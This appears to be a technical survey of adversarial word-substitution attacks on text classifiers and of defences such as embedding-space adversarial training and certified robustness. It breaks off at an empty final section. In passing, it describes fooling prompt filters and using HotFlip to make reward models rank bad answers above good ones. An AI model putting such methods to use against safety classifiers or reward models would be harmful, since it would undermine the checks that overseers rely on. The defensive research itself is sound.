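# Adversarial training and certified defences for text classifiers, and whether latent-space attacks break them

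## Text classifiers, adversarial examples and the two kinds of defence

A text classifier is a model that takes text and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Email providers use text classifiers to catch spam, and social media platforms use them to find hate speech, rumours and extremist posts. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers these last three uses. A filter that screens a chatbot's prompts for malicious instructions is also a text classifier.

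In each of these uses, someone gains when the classifier makes a mistake. A user whose post the filter has caught can reword it, keep the message and post it again. Chai and colleagues list earlier measurements of such attacks, including one in which altering single characters lowered a spam detector's F1 score (which falls with both missed spam and false alarms) from 82% to 44%.

Researchers defend text classifiers against adversarial examples in two main ways. Adversarial training trains the model on altered inputs so that it learns to label them correctly. Certified defences come with a proof that no rewording within a stated set can change the output. Both depend on which rewordings researchers choose to defend against, and making that choice is much of the difficulty.

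### From a sentence to a label

In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier on film reviews from IMDB, and it was right on about 90% of test reviews. They gave it a review that begins "This movie had terrible acting, terrible plot, and terrible choice of actors."

The program first splits the text into tokens, which here are whole words. It then looks up each token in a table and replaces it with its embedding, a list of 300 numbers. Words used in similar ways have similar embeddings. A recurrent network processes the embeddings in order and produces a hidden state at each word, a list of 128 numbers that depends on that word and the words before it. The model averages the hidden states, and a last layer turns the average into a probability for each label. For this review, the model gave the label "negative" a probability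 of 78.0%.

BERT, the pre-trained language model that most of the later experiments attack, follows the same steps from tokens to embeddings to hidden states to a label. But it keeps common words whole and splits rare ones into pieces, and it passes the embeddings through twelve layers of hidden states with 768 numbers per token.

Everything after the table lookup is continuous arithmetic, so a slight shift in an embedding changes the probabilities slightly. The lookup is discrete. The table holds tens of thousands of embeddings, and nearly every other point in the 300-dimensional space corresponds to no word.

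### Adversarial examples, and why text is not like images

Alzantot and colleagues then changed five words of the review. They replaced "terrible" with "horrific" twice and "horrifying" once, "considered" with "regarded", and "kids" with "youngsters". The classifier now labelled the review positive with 59.8% confidence, though it was still clearly negative to any reader. The altered review is an adversarial example, an input that someone has changed to make the classifier err without changing the correct label. Changing one word can be enough. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) report a review whose author has "finally found a movie worse than" some other film. Their classifier labelled it negative, but switched to positive when "discovered" replaced "found".

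People have to judge whether the correct label has stayed the same, and some cases are close. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, show an enthusiastic review that calls a film "funny as hell". Replacing "funny" with "laughable" changed the classifier's output from positive at 96.72% to negative at 74.78%. The rest of the review still recommends the film, so the correct label is probably still positive, but "laughable" is usually an insult, so the classifier's change of answer is understandable. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2018), in *HotFlip*, warn of a clearer case, in which replacing "good" with "bad" in "this was a good movie" changes the correct label and the classifier should change its answer.

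This problem hardly arises with images, where research on adversarial examples began. In the standard example, a network correctly labels a photograph of a panda with 57.7% confidence. After the attacker adds a faint pattern of noise, the network labels it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, though to a person it looks like the same panda. The attack works because pixel values vary almost continuously and viewers don't notice a tiny change to every pixel. Near-continuous values let the attacker follow the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the input raises the classifier's error fastest.

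Words, unlike pixels, cannot be changed by tiny amounts. Readers can see every change to a text, and changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Ren and colleagues point out that shifting a word's embedding, as one would shift a pixel, rarely produces a vector that corresponds to a valid word. Replacing each shifted vector with the nearest word does not solve the problem, because replacements that ignore the surrounding grammar produce sentences that look odd to readers, as Alzantot and colleagues note.

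### What the attacker knows

*PivotAttack* (2026) sorts attacks on text by the attacker's knowledge of the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients. In a score-based attack, the attacker can only submit texts and see the model's probabilities, which still show whether a word swap has brought the classifier closer to an error. In a label-only attack, the attacker sees only the predicted label, which most swaps don't change. Label-only attackers therefore tend to start from a heavily altered text that already fools the model and work back towards the original, or to estimate the boundary between two labels. *SEP-Attack* (2026) describes LeapAttack, which estimates this boundary by random sampling and moves the text towards it step by step.

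An attacker with no access to the target model can write texts that fool a model of their own and hope that they also fool the target. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) tested this on three IMDB classifiers in *Is BERT Really Robust?*. Texts that fooled one classifier fooled another only 10 to 25% of the time. The range was 32 to 51% on a task with much shorter texts, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another.

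Four attacks serve as yardsticks in most of this literature.

HotFlip, by Ebrahimi and colleagues, is a white-box attack. Represent each token as a list of zeros with a single one that marks its place in the vocabulary, and let $J$ be the classifier's loss, a number that grows as its answer gets worse. The estimated gain from replacing token $a$ with token $b$ is then

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_b}-\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_a},$$

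and one gradient computation yields this estimate for every possible swap at once. The method was built for swapping characters, but it carries over to words.

TextFooler, an attack by Jin and colleagues, needs only the classifier's output scores. It deletes each word in turn to measure how far the probability of the correct label drops. Then, starting with the most influential word, it tries up to 50 near-synonyms that have the same part of speech and keep the sentence similar overall by an automatic measure. The attack cut BERT's accuracy on IMDB reviews from 90.9% to 13.6% by changing 6.1% of the words.

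PWWS, by Ren and colleagues, is also score-based and takes its synonyms from WordNet, a hand-built dictionary of word relations. It ranks words by the drop in probability that the best synonym causes, multiplied by a weight for how much the original word matters to the output. The attack cut a recurrent classifier's accuracy on IMDB reviews from 84.86% to 2.00%.

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses a second copy of BERT to propose words that fit the context, which produces more fluent text than a synonym list does. BERT proposes antonyms as readily as synonyms, so for sentiment tasks the attack uses a dictionary to filter out the antonyms. It cut accuracy on IMDB from 90.9% to 11.4% by changing 4.4% of the words, and needed 454 queries per review, compared with 1,134 for TextFooler.

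These attacks are old for this field but remain in use. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, still assume an attacker who runs TextFooler or PWWS and can read the model's confidence scores but not its weights. *TextAttack* (2020) has helped keep them in use by packaging published attacks as recipes, each with a stated search method, type of swap and set of limits, so that researchers can run the same attack on different models.

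How robust a classifier appears can depend heavily on which rewordings an attack is allowed to make. When Ebrahimi and colleagues applied HotFlip to words, they allowed at most two swaps and required each new word to have the same part of speech as the old one and an embedding with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to the old word's (1 means the same direction). They found only 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the reviews that the classifier had got right. TextFooler, which accepts synonyms down to a similarity of 0.7, was run on a network of the same design and on similar one-sentence film reviews. It cut accuracy from 78.0% to 2.8% while changing about 15% of the words. The two attacks search differently and measure similarity with different embeddings, so the thresholds are not strictly comparable.

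### The allowed set and the defences built on it

A defence therefore has to state what it defends against. The allowed set is the set of altered texts against which a defence claims to hold. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, give the usual definition for synonym swaps. Write the input as a sequence of words $x=\langle w_1,\dots,w_N\rangle$, and let $S(w)$ be the words nearest to $w$ in an embedding space. The allowed set is

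$$A(x)=\{\langle w'_1,\dots,w'_N\rangle : w'_i\in S(w_i)\cup\{w_i\}\}.$$

The attacker may keep each word or replace it with one of its neighbours, independently of the other words. A classifier $f$ is robust at an input $x$ with correct label $y$ if $f(x')=y$ for every $x'$ in $A(x)$.

Such sets are too large to check one version at a time. Jia and colleagues allowed up to eight neighbours per word and discarded swaps that were implausible according to a language model, and the median IMDB review still had $10^{31}$ permitted versions. Thirty-three words with eight substitutes each are enough to pass that number. Giving all synonyms the same embedding would stop swaps from affecting the classifier, but it can also merge words with opposite meanings, because each neighbour has neighbours of its own. When Jia and colleagues followed these chains through a vocabulary of 50,000 words, 19,122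 words ended up in a single group that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

Adversarial training trains a model on a small sample of the allowed set and relies on it to generalise to the rest. Early trials with written-out texts were discouraging. Alzantot and colleagues added 1,000 adversarial reviews to the training data. The retrained model labelled nearly all of those reviews correctly but was no harder to fool with new ones. Jin and colleagues did a little better, raising BERT's accuracy against TextFooler on one-sentence reviews from 11.5% to 18.7%. Writing the examples is also slow because each one requires a search. This is one reason later methods use embedding-space adversarial training, which shifts embeddings during training instead of writing new text.

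A certified defence analyses the whole allowed set at once, for instance by bounding the network's output over all of it. If the analysis succeeds for a given input, it produces a certificate, which is a proof, either exact or with a stated confidence, that the prediction is constant over the set. The proof covers only the set the defender specified. Bouri and colleagues observe that many certified defences assume access to the attacker's synonym list, which they say is often unrealistic.

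### Accuracy under attack and certified accuracy

A classifier's true robust accuracy is the share of test inputs on which it is right for every text in the allowed set. With $10^{31}$ versions of a review, we cannot measure it directly, but we can find upper and lower bounds on it.

Accuracy under attack is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after a particular attack. If the attack makes only allowed changes, this is an upper bound on the model's true accuracy against all allowed changes, because the attack may miss one that would fool the model. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which a certificate exists. It is a lower bound, because the proof method can be too coarse to certify a text that is in fact safe.

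Jia and colleagues measured both on 1,000 IMDB reviews for a convolutional network trained in three ways. They used a version of Alzantot's attack that combines and mutates candidate texts over many rounds. The figures below are their percentages converted to numbers of reviews.

| Training | Still correct after the attack | Certified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 79 | 1 | 78 |
| With random synonym swaps added to the data | 352 | 3 | 349 |
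| Aimed at the certificate | 750 | 742 | 8 |

The true robust accuracy of the network in the last row lies between 74.2% and 75.0%. The middle row is much less informative, because the attack failed on 349 reviews that no proof covers, and a stronger attack might break any number of them. Computing certificates for the 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the attack took more than three hours. However, obtaining these certificates meant that accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 89% with normal training to 81%.

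Many papers instead report an attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs on which the attack changes the prediction. Usually only inputs that the model classified correctly are attacked, so the rate is usually the drop in accuracy divided by the original accuracy. For example, TextFooler reduced a recurrent IMDB classifier's accuracy from 89.8% to 0.3%, which is a success rate of 99.7%.

None of these figures covers changes outside the allowed set, where an attacker could in principle fool the best network in the table on all 742 certified reviews without contradicting any proof. The benchmark attacks change a text one token at a time, and the defences were developed against such changes or against small shifts of the embeddings. An attacker can also shift a hidden vector that represents the whole sentence and decode the result into readable text, an approach with roots in 2017 work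 that Jin and colleagues cite among the early attacks. The decoded sentence can differ from the original in words, order and length at once. Do defences built around word swaps or small vector shifts still hold against this kind of attack?

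## How adversarial training on embeddings works

Embedding-space adversarial training uses the gradient to shift the input's embeddings a small distance in the direction that most raises the loss, then trains the model to give the correct label anyway. This avoids the slow search for adversarial examples in text.

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) adapted the method from image research to text in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*. They trained recurrent networks on film reviews and four other datasets. Most later methods change only one part of their procedure.

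### The worst shift of a given length

Join the embeddings of all the words in a text end to end into one long vector $s$. An IMDB review has 239 words on average, so with 256 numbers per word, as in this experiment, $s$ has about 61,000 numbers. Let $J(s,y;\theta)$ be the loss of a model with weights $\theta$ on a text whose correct label is $y$. Ordinary training looks for weights that make $J$ small on average. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep $J$ small even after the worst shift $r$ of length at most $\epsilon$:

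$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,y)}\Big[\max_{\|r\|\le\epsilon} J(s+r,\,y;\,\theta)\Big].$$

The maximum inside the brackets cannot be computed exactly for a neural network. Over a short distance, though, the loss is nearly a straight slope. If $g$ is the gradient of $J$ at $s$, then

$$J(s+r,y;\theta)\approx J(s,y;\theta)+g\cdot r.$$

The product $g\cdot r$ equals $\|g\|\,\|r\|$ times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It is largest when $r$ points the same way as $g$ and uses its whole allowance of length, which gives

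$$r=\epsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|}.$$

This shift raises the loss by about $\epsilon\|g\|$. Suppose a text is one word with a two-dimensional embedding, the gradient is $g=(3,4)$ and $\epsilon=0.5$. The gradient has length 5, so $r=0.5\times(0.6,\,0.8)=(0.3,\,0.4)$, and the loss rises by about 2.5.

A training step therefore needs two passes through the network. The first pass computes the ordinary loss and, by backpropagation, its gradient with respect to the embeddings. The second computes the loss at $s+r$. The weight update lowers the sum of the two losses, treating $r$ as a constant.

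Random noise of the same length as $r$ raises the loss much less, because in a space of $n$ dimensions the cosine between a random vector and the gradient is typically around $1/\sqrt{n}$. For the average review that is about 1/250, so noise would raise the loss by roughly 1/250 as much. Miyato and colleagues tested noise as a control on IMDB. Training with noise on the labelled reviews reduced the baseline error rate from 7.39% to 7.20%, while training with adversarial shifts reduced it to 6.21%.

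### Normalised embeddings and unlabelled text

The model has a cheap way out of this training. Because $\epsilon$ is fixed, the model can multiply all its embeddings by ten and shrink the weights of the next layer to match. Its outputs stay the same, but a shift of length 0.5 now matters a tenth as much. Miyato and colleagues block this by replacing each embedding $v_k$ with

$$\bar v_k=\frac{v_k-\mathrm{E}(v)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(v)}},$$

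where the mean and variance weight every word by its frequency in the training data. This pins down the overall scale of the embeddings, so $\epsilon$ keeps its meaning throughout training. Normalising did little by itself, since the baseline's error rate without it was 7.33%.

The loss $J$ depends on the correct label, so the method described so far works only on labelled text. Virtual adversarial training replaces the correct label with the model's current output. It looks for the shift that most changes the predicted probabilities, then trains the model so that this shift changes them less. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}[p\,\|\,q]=\sum_k p_k\log(p_k/q_k)$, measures the change. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they move apart.

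The one-step formula needs an adjustment here. With no shift the divergence is zero, which is its minimum, so its gradient is zero too and gives no direction. Miyato and colleagues therefore add a tiny random vector $d$ and take the gradient there:

$$g=\nabla_{s+d}\,\mathrm{KL}\big[p(\cdot\,|\,s)\,\big\|\,p(\cdot\,|\,s+d)\big],\qquad r=\epsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|}.$$

Near $s$ the divergence is approximately $\tfrac12 d^{\top}Hd$, where $H$ is its matrix of second derivatives, so the gradient at $s+d$ is approximately $Hd$. Multiplying a random vector by $H$ turns it towards the direction in which the output changes fastest. Repeating the multiplication (the power method) would find that direction more precisely, but a single round takes little computation.

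This calculation uses no labels, so the researchers could train on IMDB's 50,000 unlabelled reviews as well as its 25,000 labelled ones. The error rate fell to 5.91%, about the same as the best published result of the time, 5.94%. On Rotten Tomatoes, however, virtual adversarial training alone raised the error rate from 17.9% to 19.1%. That dataset has 9,596 labelled snippets, to which the researchers added 7.9 million unlabelled Amazon reviews. They suspect that the loss on the unlabelled text outweighed the loss on the labels.

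Both kinds of training also rearranged the embeddings. In the baseline model, "bad" was the third nearest neighbour of "good", because the two words appear in the same grammatical positions and the model was pretrained as a language model. After adversarial training it was the 19th nearest, and after virtual adversarial training the 21st.

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow write that their training is "no longer intended as a defense against an adversary", since a shifted embedding does not map to any word and an attacker presumably cannot reach the embedding layer. They offer it "exclusively" as a regulariser, a way to keep a model from overfitting its training data. Later researchers who cite the method as a defence give it a purpose its inventors had ruled out.

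### Several steps instead of one

The straight-slope approximation gets worse as the shift gets longer. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard remedy from image research, takes several short steps and recomputes the gradient after each. With $\delta_t$ for the shift after $t$ steps, $g_t$ for the gradient at $s+\delta_t$ and $\alpha$ for the step size,

$$\delta_{t+1}=\Pi_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\!\left(\delta_t+\alpha\,\frac{g_t}{\|g_t\|}\right).$$

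The symbol $\Pi$ stands for projection, which pulls the shift back to the surface of the ball of radius $\epsilon$ if a step ends outside it. Plain PGD training runs the network forwards and backwards $K$ times to find the shift but trains only on the last point, so most of the computation goes into finding a shift that is used once.

FreeLB, the method of Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, puts the intermediate points to use. Each backward pass that computes the gradient for the embeddings can also yield the gradient for the weights at almost no extra cost. FreeLB adds up these weight gradients over the $K$ steps and updates the weights once at the end. In effect it minimises

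$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,y)}\Big[\frac1K\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}J(s+\delta_t,\,y;\,\theta)\Big],$$

as if each text had come with $K$ shifted copies of itself. An earlier shortcut, FreeAT, updated the weights after every step, but then each shift was aimed at a model that had already changed. In practice $K$ was 2 or 3. Since $\delta_0$ is random, a run with $K=2$ trains on one randomly shifted copy and one copy that has taken a single step uphill.

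FreeLB also treats dropout differently. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, and if different parts are off at each step, every step attacks a slightly different network. FreeLB keeps the same parts off for all $K$ steps, which raised the score on CoLA, a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical, from 69.3 to 71.1. FreeLB does not normalise the embeddings. Brief fine-tuning probably gives a pre-trained model little opportunity to inflate them, though nothing in the objective prevents it.

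SMART keeps a single step and changes the loss. Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, start from virtual adversarial training, take the divergence in both directions, and limit each coordinate of the shift separately to $10^{-5}$ instead of limiting the total length. The regulariser that they add to the ordinary loss is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{\|\tilde s_i-s_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\Big(\mathrm{KL}\big[p(\cdot|\tilde s_i)\,\|\,p(\cdot|s_i)\big]+\mathrm{KL}\big[p(\cdot|s_i)\,\|\,p(\cdot|\tilde s_i)\big]\Big).$$

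A model with a low value here gives nearly the same answer everywhere in a tiny box around each training text. SMART also penalizes how far each weight update moves the model's outputs, to stop fine-tuning from wiping out what the model learned in pre-training. This part of SMART doesn't use shifted embeddings.

FreeLB's starting shift is random and its length limit applies to the text as a whole. Li and Qiu (2020), in *TAVAT*, change both inside the FreeLB loop. The same token tends to carry similar information in different sentences, they reason, so a shift that worked on it before is a better starting point than noise. They store the latest shift for every token in the vocabulary and start from it the next time the token comes up. They also scale the shift $\eta_i$ of token $i$ by

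$$n_i=\frac{\|\eta_i\|}{\max_j\|\eta_j\|},$$

so that tokens that already have large shifts may move further and unimportant ones stay close to where they were. A limit on the whole text still applies afterwards, and an ordinary FreeLB shift runs alongside the token-wise one.

### The gains on unaltered text

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Zhu and colleagues cite drops of as much as 10% on one standard dataset and 15% on another. On text it raised accuracy, and the FreeLB, SMART and TAVAT papers are mainly about that improvement.

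FreeLB, SMART and TAVAT were all tested on GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks with one overall score. In September 2019 FreeLB raised the score of BERT-base from 78.3 to 79.4, and that of an ensemble of RoBERTa-large models (RoBERTa is a successor to BERT with longer pre-training) from 88.5 to 88.8. By December 2019 SMART, combined with training on several tasks at once, had reached 89.9, just above the 89.7 scored by T5, a model with 11 billion parameters. In 2020 TAVAT brought BERT-base to 80.9.

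These records were beaten long ago, and even at the time the choice of model mattered far more than adversarial training. Replacing BERT-base with the RoBERTa ensemble, without adversarial training, added 10.2 points. The benchmark also had little room left for improvement, since its human baseline was 87.1. *Improving Gradient-based Adversarial Training for Text Classification by Contrastive Learning and Auto-Encoder* (Qiu, Zhang and Zhou, 2021), a follow-up to FreeLB, raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.2 points on four classification datasets.

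It is also unclear how much of SMART's gain came from the shifted embeddings. Jiang and colleagues tested SMART on BERT-base with each component removed in turn. On MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another and has 393,000 training examples, accuracy was 84.5% with ordinary fine-tuning and 85.6% with SMART. It fell to 84.8% without the adversarial regulariser, so most of the gain depended on it. RTE is a similar task with only 2,500 examples. SMART raised accuracy much more there, from 63.5% to 71.2%, but the model still reached 70.8% without the adversarial regulariser. Either component alone could deliver nearly the whole improvement, which suggests that any sensible method of limiting overfitting would have worked about as well on small datasets.

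Adversarial training on embeddings does make models more resistant to small shifts in the embeddings. Zhu and colleagues used 2,000 PGD steps to search for the small shift that most increased the loss on each correctly classified text. On CoLA, the median increase was $6.1\times10^{-4}$ for an ordinary model and $1.4\times10^{-4}$ for one trained with FreeLB. On news articles, Qiu and colleagues found that under a PGD attack on the embeddings, an ordinary model was 70.2% accurate and a FreeLB model 78.0%. However, both tests shifted the embedding vectors without changing any words in the text.

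### How far the shifted vectors are from other words

In the two-dimensional example, if the word's embedding is at $(0,0)$, the shifted vector is at $(0.3,0.4)$, a distance of 0.5 away. The model trains on this vector even though it matches no word's embedding. If the nearest other word is 1.8 from the original, the shifted vector is at least $1.8-0.5=1.3$ from any other word, so converting it back to text by looking up the nearest word returns the original. The shift would have to be longer than 0.9, half the distance to the nearest other word, to produce a different word.

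Real models look similar. *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks* (Yang, Wang and He, 2022) measures the average distance between words as 1.48 in BERT-base and 8.54 in GloVe, a widely used table of word embeddings. In the normalised embeddings of Miyato and colleagues, each of the 256 coordinates has a variance of 1, so two words drawn at random from running text are about $\sqrt{2\times256}\approx23$ apart. The table compares the limits used in training with these distances.

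| Method | Largest shift if one word takes all of it | Shift per word if spread evenly | Distance between two words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miyato and colleagues, IMDB | 5.0 | 0.32 (239 words) | about 23 |
| FreeLB, on RoBERTa-large | 0.15 to 0.6, depending on the task | 0.03 to 0.12 (25 tokens) | 1.48 (BERT-base) |
| SMART, on BERT-base | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 1.48 |

The comparison is rough because FreeLB's limits come from a different model than the 1.48. More importantly, a shifted vector's decoding depends on the nearest neighbour, and an average over all pairs of words overstates the distance to it. A FreeLB shift of 0.6 that fell entirely on one token might sometimes cross the halfway point to the nearest neighbour, but a SMART shift, some 5,000 times shorter than the average distance, almost certainly never does.

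The ball of radius $\epsilon$ that Zhu and colleagues use is too small to contain most word swaps, so an attacker who edits text can reach embeddings outside the region covered by adversarial training. They call their embedding attacker "strictly stronger" than one who edits text because it can make changes that no edit can, but that would be true only if the ball also contained the edits.

Qiu and colleagues raise the related problem that nobody knows what word a shifted embedding stands for. One of their two methods trains the model to recover the original words from the shifted embeddings while it also predicts the label. When they attacked the trained model's embeddings and read off the words it recovered, some sentences had changed. "Outer-space buffs might love this film, but others will find its pleasures intermittent" came back with "would" for "might" and "occasional" for "intermittent".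 An ordinary model labelled the original sentence negative and the altered one positive. So a shifted embedding can correspond to a new sentence if a trained decoder reads it using the whole context. The training methods above include no such decoder and no check that shifted embeddings correspond to sentences.

The training might still help against real rewordings, for two reasons. If a model's output changes little near each word's embedding, it may also change fairly little further out. Defenders would also want "bad" to move away from "good" and true synonyms to move closer together, as happened around "great" in the experiments of Miyato and colleagues. But the training objective guarantees neither effect, so the protection has to be measured on altered text.

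Raising $\epsilon$ until the ball reaches neighbouring words is not a good solution either, because those neighbours can have opposite meanings. In the baseline model of Miyato and colleagues, the four words nearest to "good" by cosine distance were "great", "decent", "bad" and "excellent", in that order. A ball around "good" that includes "excellent" would also include "bad", and the model would have to learn to ignore the difference between "good" and "bad".

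### Shifts that stay among a word's synonyms

Using the convex hull of a word and its synonyms avoids this problem. The hull is the smallest convex region that contains all their embeddings, and it consists of every weighted average of those embeddings with non-negative weights that add up to 1. If the word in the example sits at $(0,0)$ and has synonyms at $(1.8,0)$ and $(0,2)$, the hull is the triangle between the three points. A word with the opposite meaning at $(-1.9,0)$ is outside the triangle, though it would be inside any ball centred on the original word that reached both synonyms.

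Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, make this case for the hull and also compare it with the smallest box that contains the synonyms, the shape that Jia and colleagues used for their certificates. The box contains every synonym, but the useless space in it grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Their method, Adversarial Sparse Convex Combination (ASCC), replaces the embedding of word $i$ with

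$$\hat v_i=\sum_j w_{ij}\,v(u_{ij}),\qquad w_{ij}=\frac{\exp(\hat w_{ij})}{\sum_k\exp(\hat w_{ik})},$$

where the $u_{ij}$ are the word itself and its synonyms. The numbers $\hat w_{ij}$ can take any value and the weights will still be positive and add up to 1. The attack can therefore follow the gradient freely and never leave the hull, with no need for projection.

Most points in the hull are still not words. ASCC therefore subtracts an entropy penalty, $-\sum_j w_{ij}\log w_{ij}$, from the objective that the attack maximises. Entropy is zero when one weight is 1 and the others are 0, so the penalty pushes the attack towards a single real synonym. In the ASCC paper's ablation, the penalty raised accuracy against the PWWS attack from 61.6% to 75.7%, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from training close to real words rather than just anywhere between them.

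Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble (DNE) samples random points from the same hull (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2020, *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble*). It draws the weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random sets of positive numbers that add up to 1. One parameter controls how evenly the weight is spread. When it is near zero, almost all the weight falls on one word, so the sample is nearly the same as swapping in that word. When it is very large, the sample is close to the plain average of the synonyms. From each sampled point, DNE takes a few gradient steps on the weights to look for a point in the hull that raises the model's loss, and it adds every point along the way to the training data.

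DNE also enlarges the region during training to prepare the classifier for text that an attacker has already changed. At test time, the classifier samples several points from the hull around each word it receives and averages the resulting predictions, giving more weight to the confident ones. If an attacker has replaced a word with a synonym, the classifier samples from the hull around the synonym, which may overlap very little with the hull around the original word. A model trained only on the original hull may not have trained on many of the points sampled there. Zhou and colleagues therefore include synonyms of synonyms in training, at less than half the expected weight. They stop at two hops, which seems wise given that chains of synonyms led Jia and colleagues from "good" to "terrible". Averaging over samples resembles the voting behind some certified defences, but DNE provides no certificate.

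Both hull methods change how the embeddings are updated during training. A point in the hull is a mixture of synonyms, so the gradient reaches every synonym that contributes to it, and one update moves the whole group together. Training on real swaps moves one synonym at a time, which distorts their relative positions and can undo the protection gained earlier. Zhou and colleagues believe this difference is the main reason their method works. The explanation is plausible, and Dong and colleagues make a similar argument for ASCC.

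The fast gradient projection method drops the in-between points altogether and trains on real text. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method against Synonym Substitution based Text Attacks*, give each synonym $w'$ of a word $w$ the score

$$(w'-w)\cdot\nabla_w J,$$

where the letters now stand for the embeddings. In the running example, with $g=(3,4)$, the synonym at $(1.8,0)$ scores $3\times1.8=5.4$ and the one at $(0,2)$ scores $4\times2=8$. The method picks the synonym at $(0,2)$. Its estimated effect on the loss is more than three times the 2.5 that the small shift achieved, though a straight-line estimate over a distance of 2 deserves less trust than one over 0.5.

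By the chain rule, this is the same estimate that HotFlip uses, restricted to synonyms. If the loss were linear, its maximum over the hull would be at a corner, and the corners are the words. The hull methods and the projection method would then pick the same swap, so they differ only to the extent that the loss is nonlinear.

The attack scores all synonyms of all words from one backward pass, makes the best swap, and repeats until the model errs or a quarter of the words have changed. Wang and colleagues found it about 20 times faster than the quickest earlier attack on text, which made it practical to write new adversarial examples throughout training, against the model as it currently stands, and not just one fixed batch as Alzantot and colleagues had done. The training loss is

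$$\tfrac12 J(x)+\tfrac12 J(x_{\text{adv}})+\tfrac12\,\big\|F(x)-F(x_{\text{adv}})\big\|,$$

where $F$ is the list of raw scores that the model gives to each label. The last term asks for similar scores on a text and its altered version, in addition to the right label on both. Wang and colleagues left the line of work that began with Miyato and colleagues out of their comparison, on the grounds that it does not aim to stop attacks.

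Keeping perturbations close to real synonyms slows training and often lowers accuracy. Yang and colleagues report that training with ASCC or with the fast gradient projection method takes dozens of times longer than standard training. When they tested a convolutional network on unaltered IMDB reviews, accuracy was 89.7% with standard training, 85.0% with the projection method and 84.8% with ASCC. On Yahoo! Answers, where the model sorts questions into ten topics, the projection method barely changed accuracy (72.5% against 72.6%), while ASCC lowered it by 3.6 points. In most of the earlier experiments, training with small shifts around each word had raised clean accuracy, perhaps because such shifts were easy for the model to handle. Treating all of a word's synonyms alike is harder, and it can discard useful evidence, such as the difference between "good" and "great" in a film review.

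## Does training on embeddings protect against real rewordings?

Adversarial training on embeddings gives no guarantee of robustness to real rewordings, so researchers have to test for it. They train the same model with and without shifts to its embeddings, attack both versions with altered text and compare the results.

Measured robustness depends heavily on the attack. A defended model can look robust because the testers designed their altered texts to fool a different model, or because they stopped searching too early. Both happen in the experiments below.

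### Old examples and fresh attacks

*Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021) argues for training on attacked text instead of shifted vectors. The researchers trained BERT on texts altered by the A2T attack, then tested it on 1,000 adversarial examples that had fooled a normally trained BERT. The table gives the percentage that the A2T-trained model labelled correctly. BAE, like BERT-ATTACK, uses BERT to propose replacement words.

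| Dataset | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 94.0 | 89.1 | 78.4 |
| Yelp reviews | 87.2 | 83.2 | 73.9 |
| One-sentence film reviews | 57.6 | 47.8 | 32.0 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 42.0 | 39.8 | 42.7 |

The retrained model classified most of these texts correctly when they were long reviews. It did much worse on single sentences and sentence pairs, perhaps because one changed word is a larger part of a short text and leaves less unchanged evidence for the model to use.

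Even the high numbers are weaker evidence for adversarial training than they seem. Jin and colleagues found that adversarial texts seldom transfer between IMDB classifiers, so a second model would probably have classified most of these reviews correctly without any adversarial training.

A real attacker would write new examples for the retrained model. When the researchers ran new attacks against the retrained BERT, the success rate ranged from 11.5% in one setting to 92.2% in another. Compared with normal training, retraining cut the success rate by up to 70.7%, but several reductions were under 3%, and in one setting the retrained model was slightly easier to fool. Training on attacked text can help, but how much depends on the attack and the dataset.

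### Larger models

Without adversarial training, larger models are not necessarily harder to fool, and on a task called WordLength, size made no difference. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) found this by attacking classifiers fine-tuned from Pythia and Qwen2.5 language models of different sizes. The attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses gradients to choose token replacements, much as HotFlip does. Attack success also rose smoothly as the attacker used more computing power, whatever the model's size.

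Model size did help once adversarial training on attacked examples began, because larger models learned more from each example. A developer with a large model may therefore need fewer altered texts to reach a given level of robustness, but still has to train on them.

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, also found no consistent benefit from size. They attacked three Skywork-Reward-V2 reward models, which grade a chatbot's answers. As far as they know, none had been adversarially trained. HotFlip needed an average of 230 token swaps to make the 1-billion-parameter model score a bad answer above a good one, compared with 308 for the 3-billion model and only 166 for the 8-billion model. The largest model was also the most vulnerable to irrelevant sentences inserted into an answer to raise its score.

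### Word swaps against models trained on shifted embeddings

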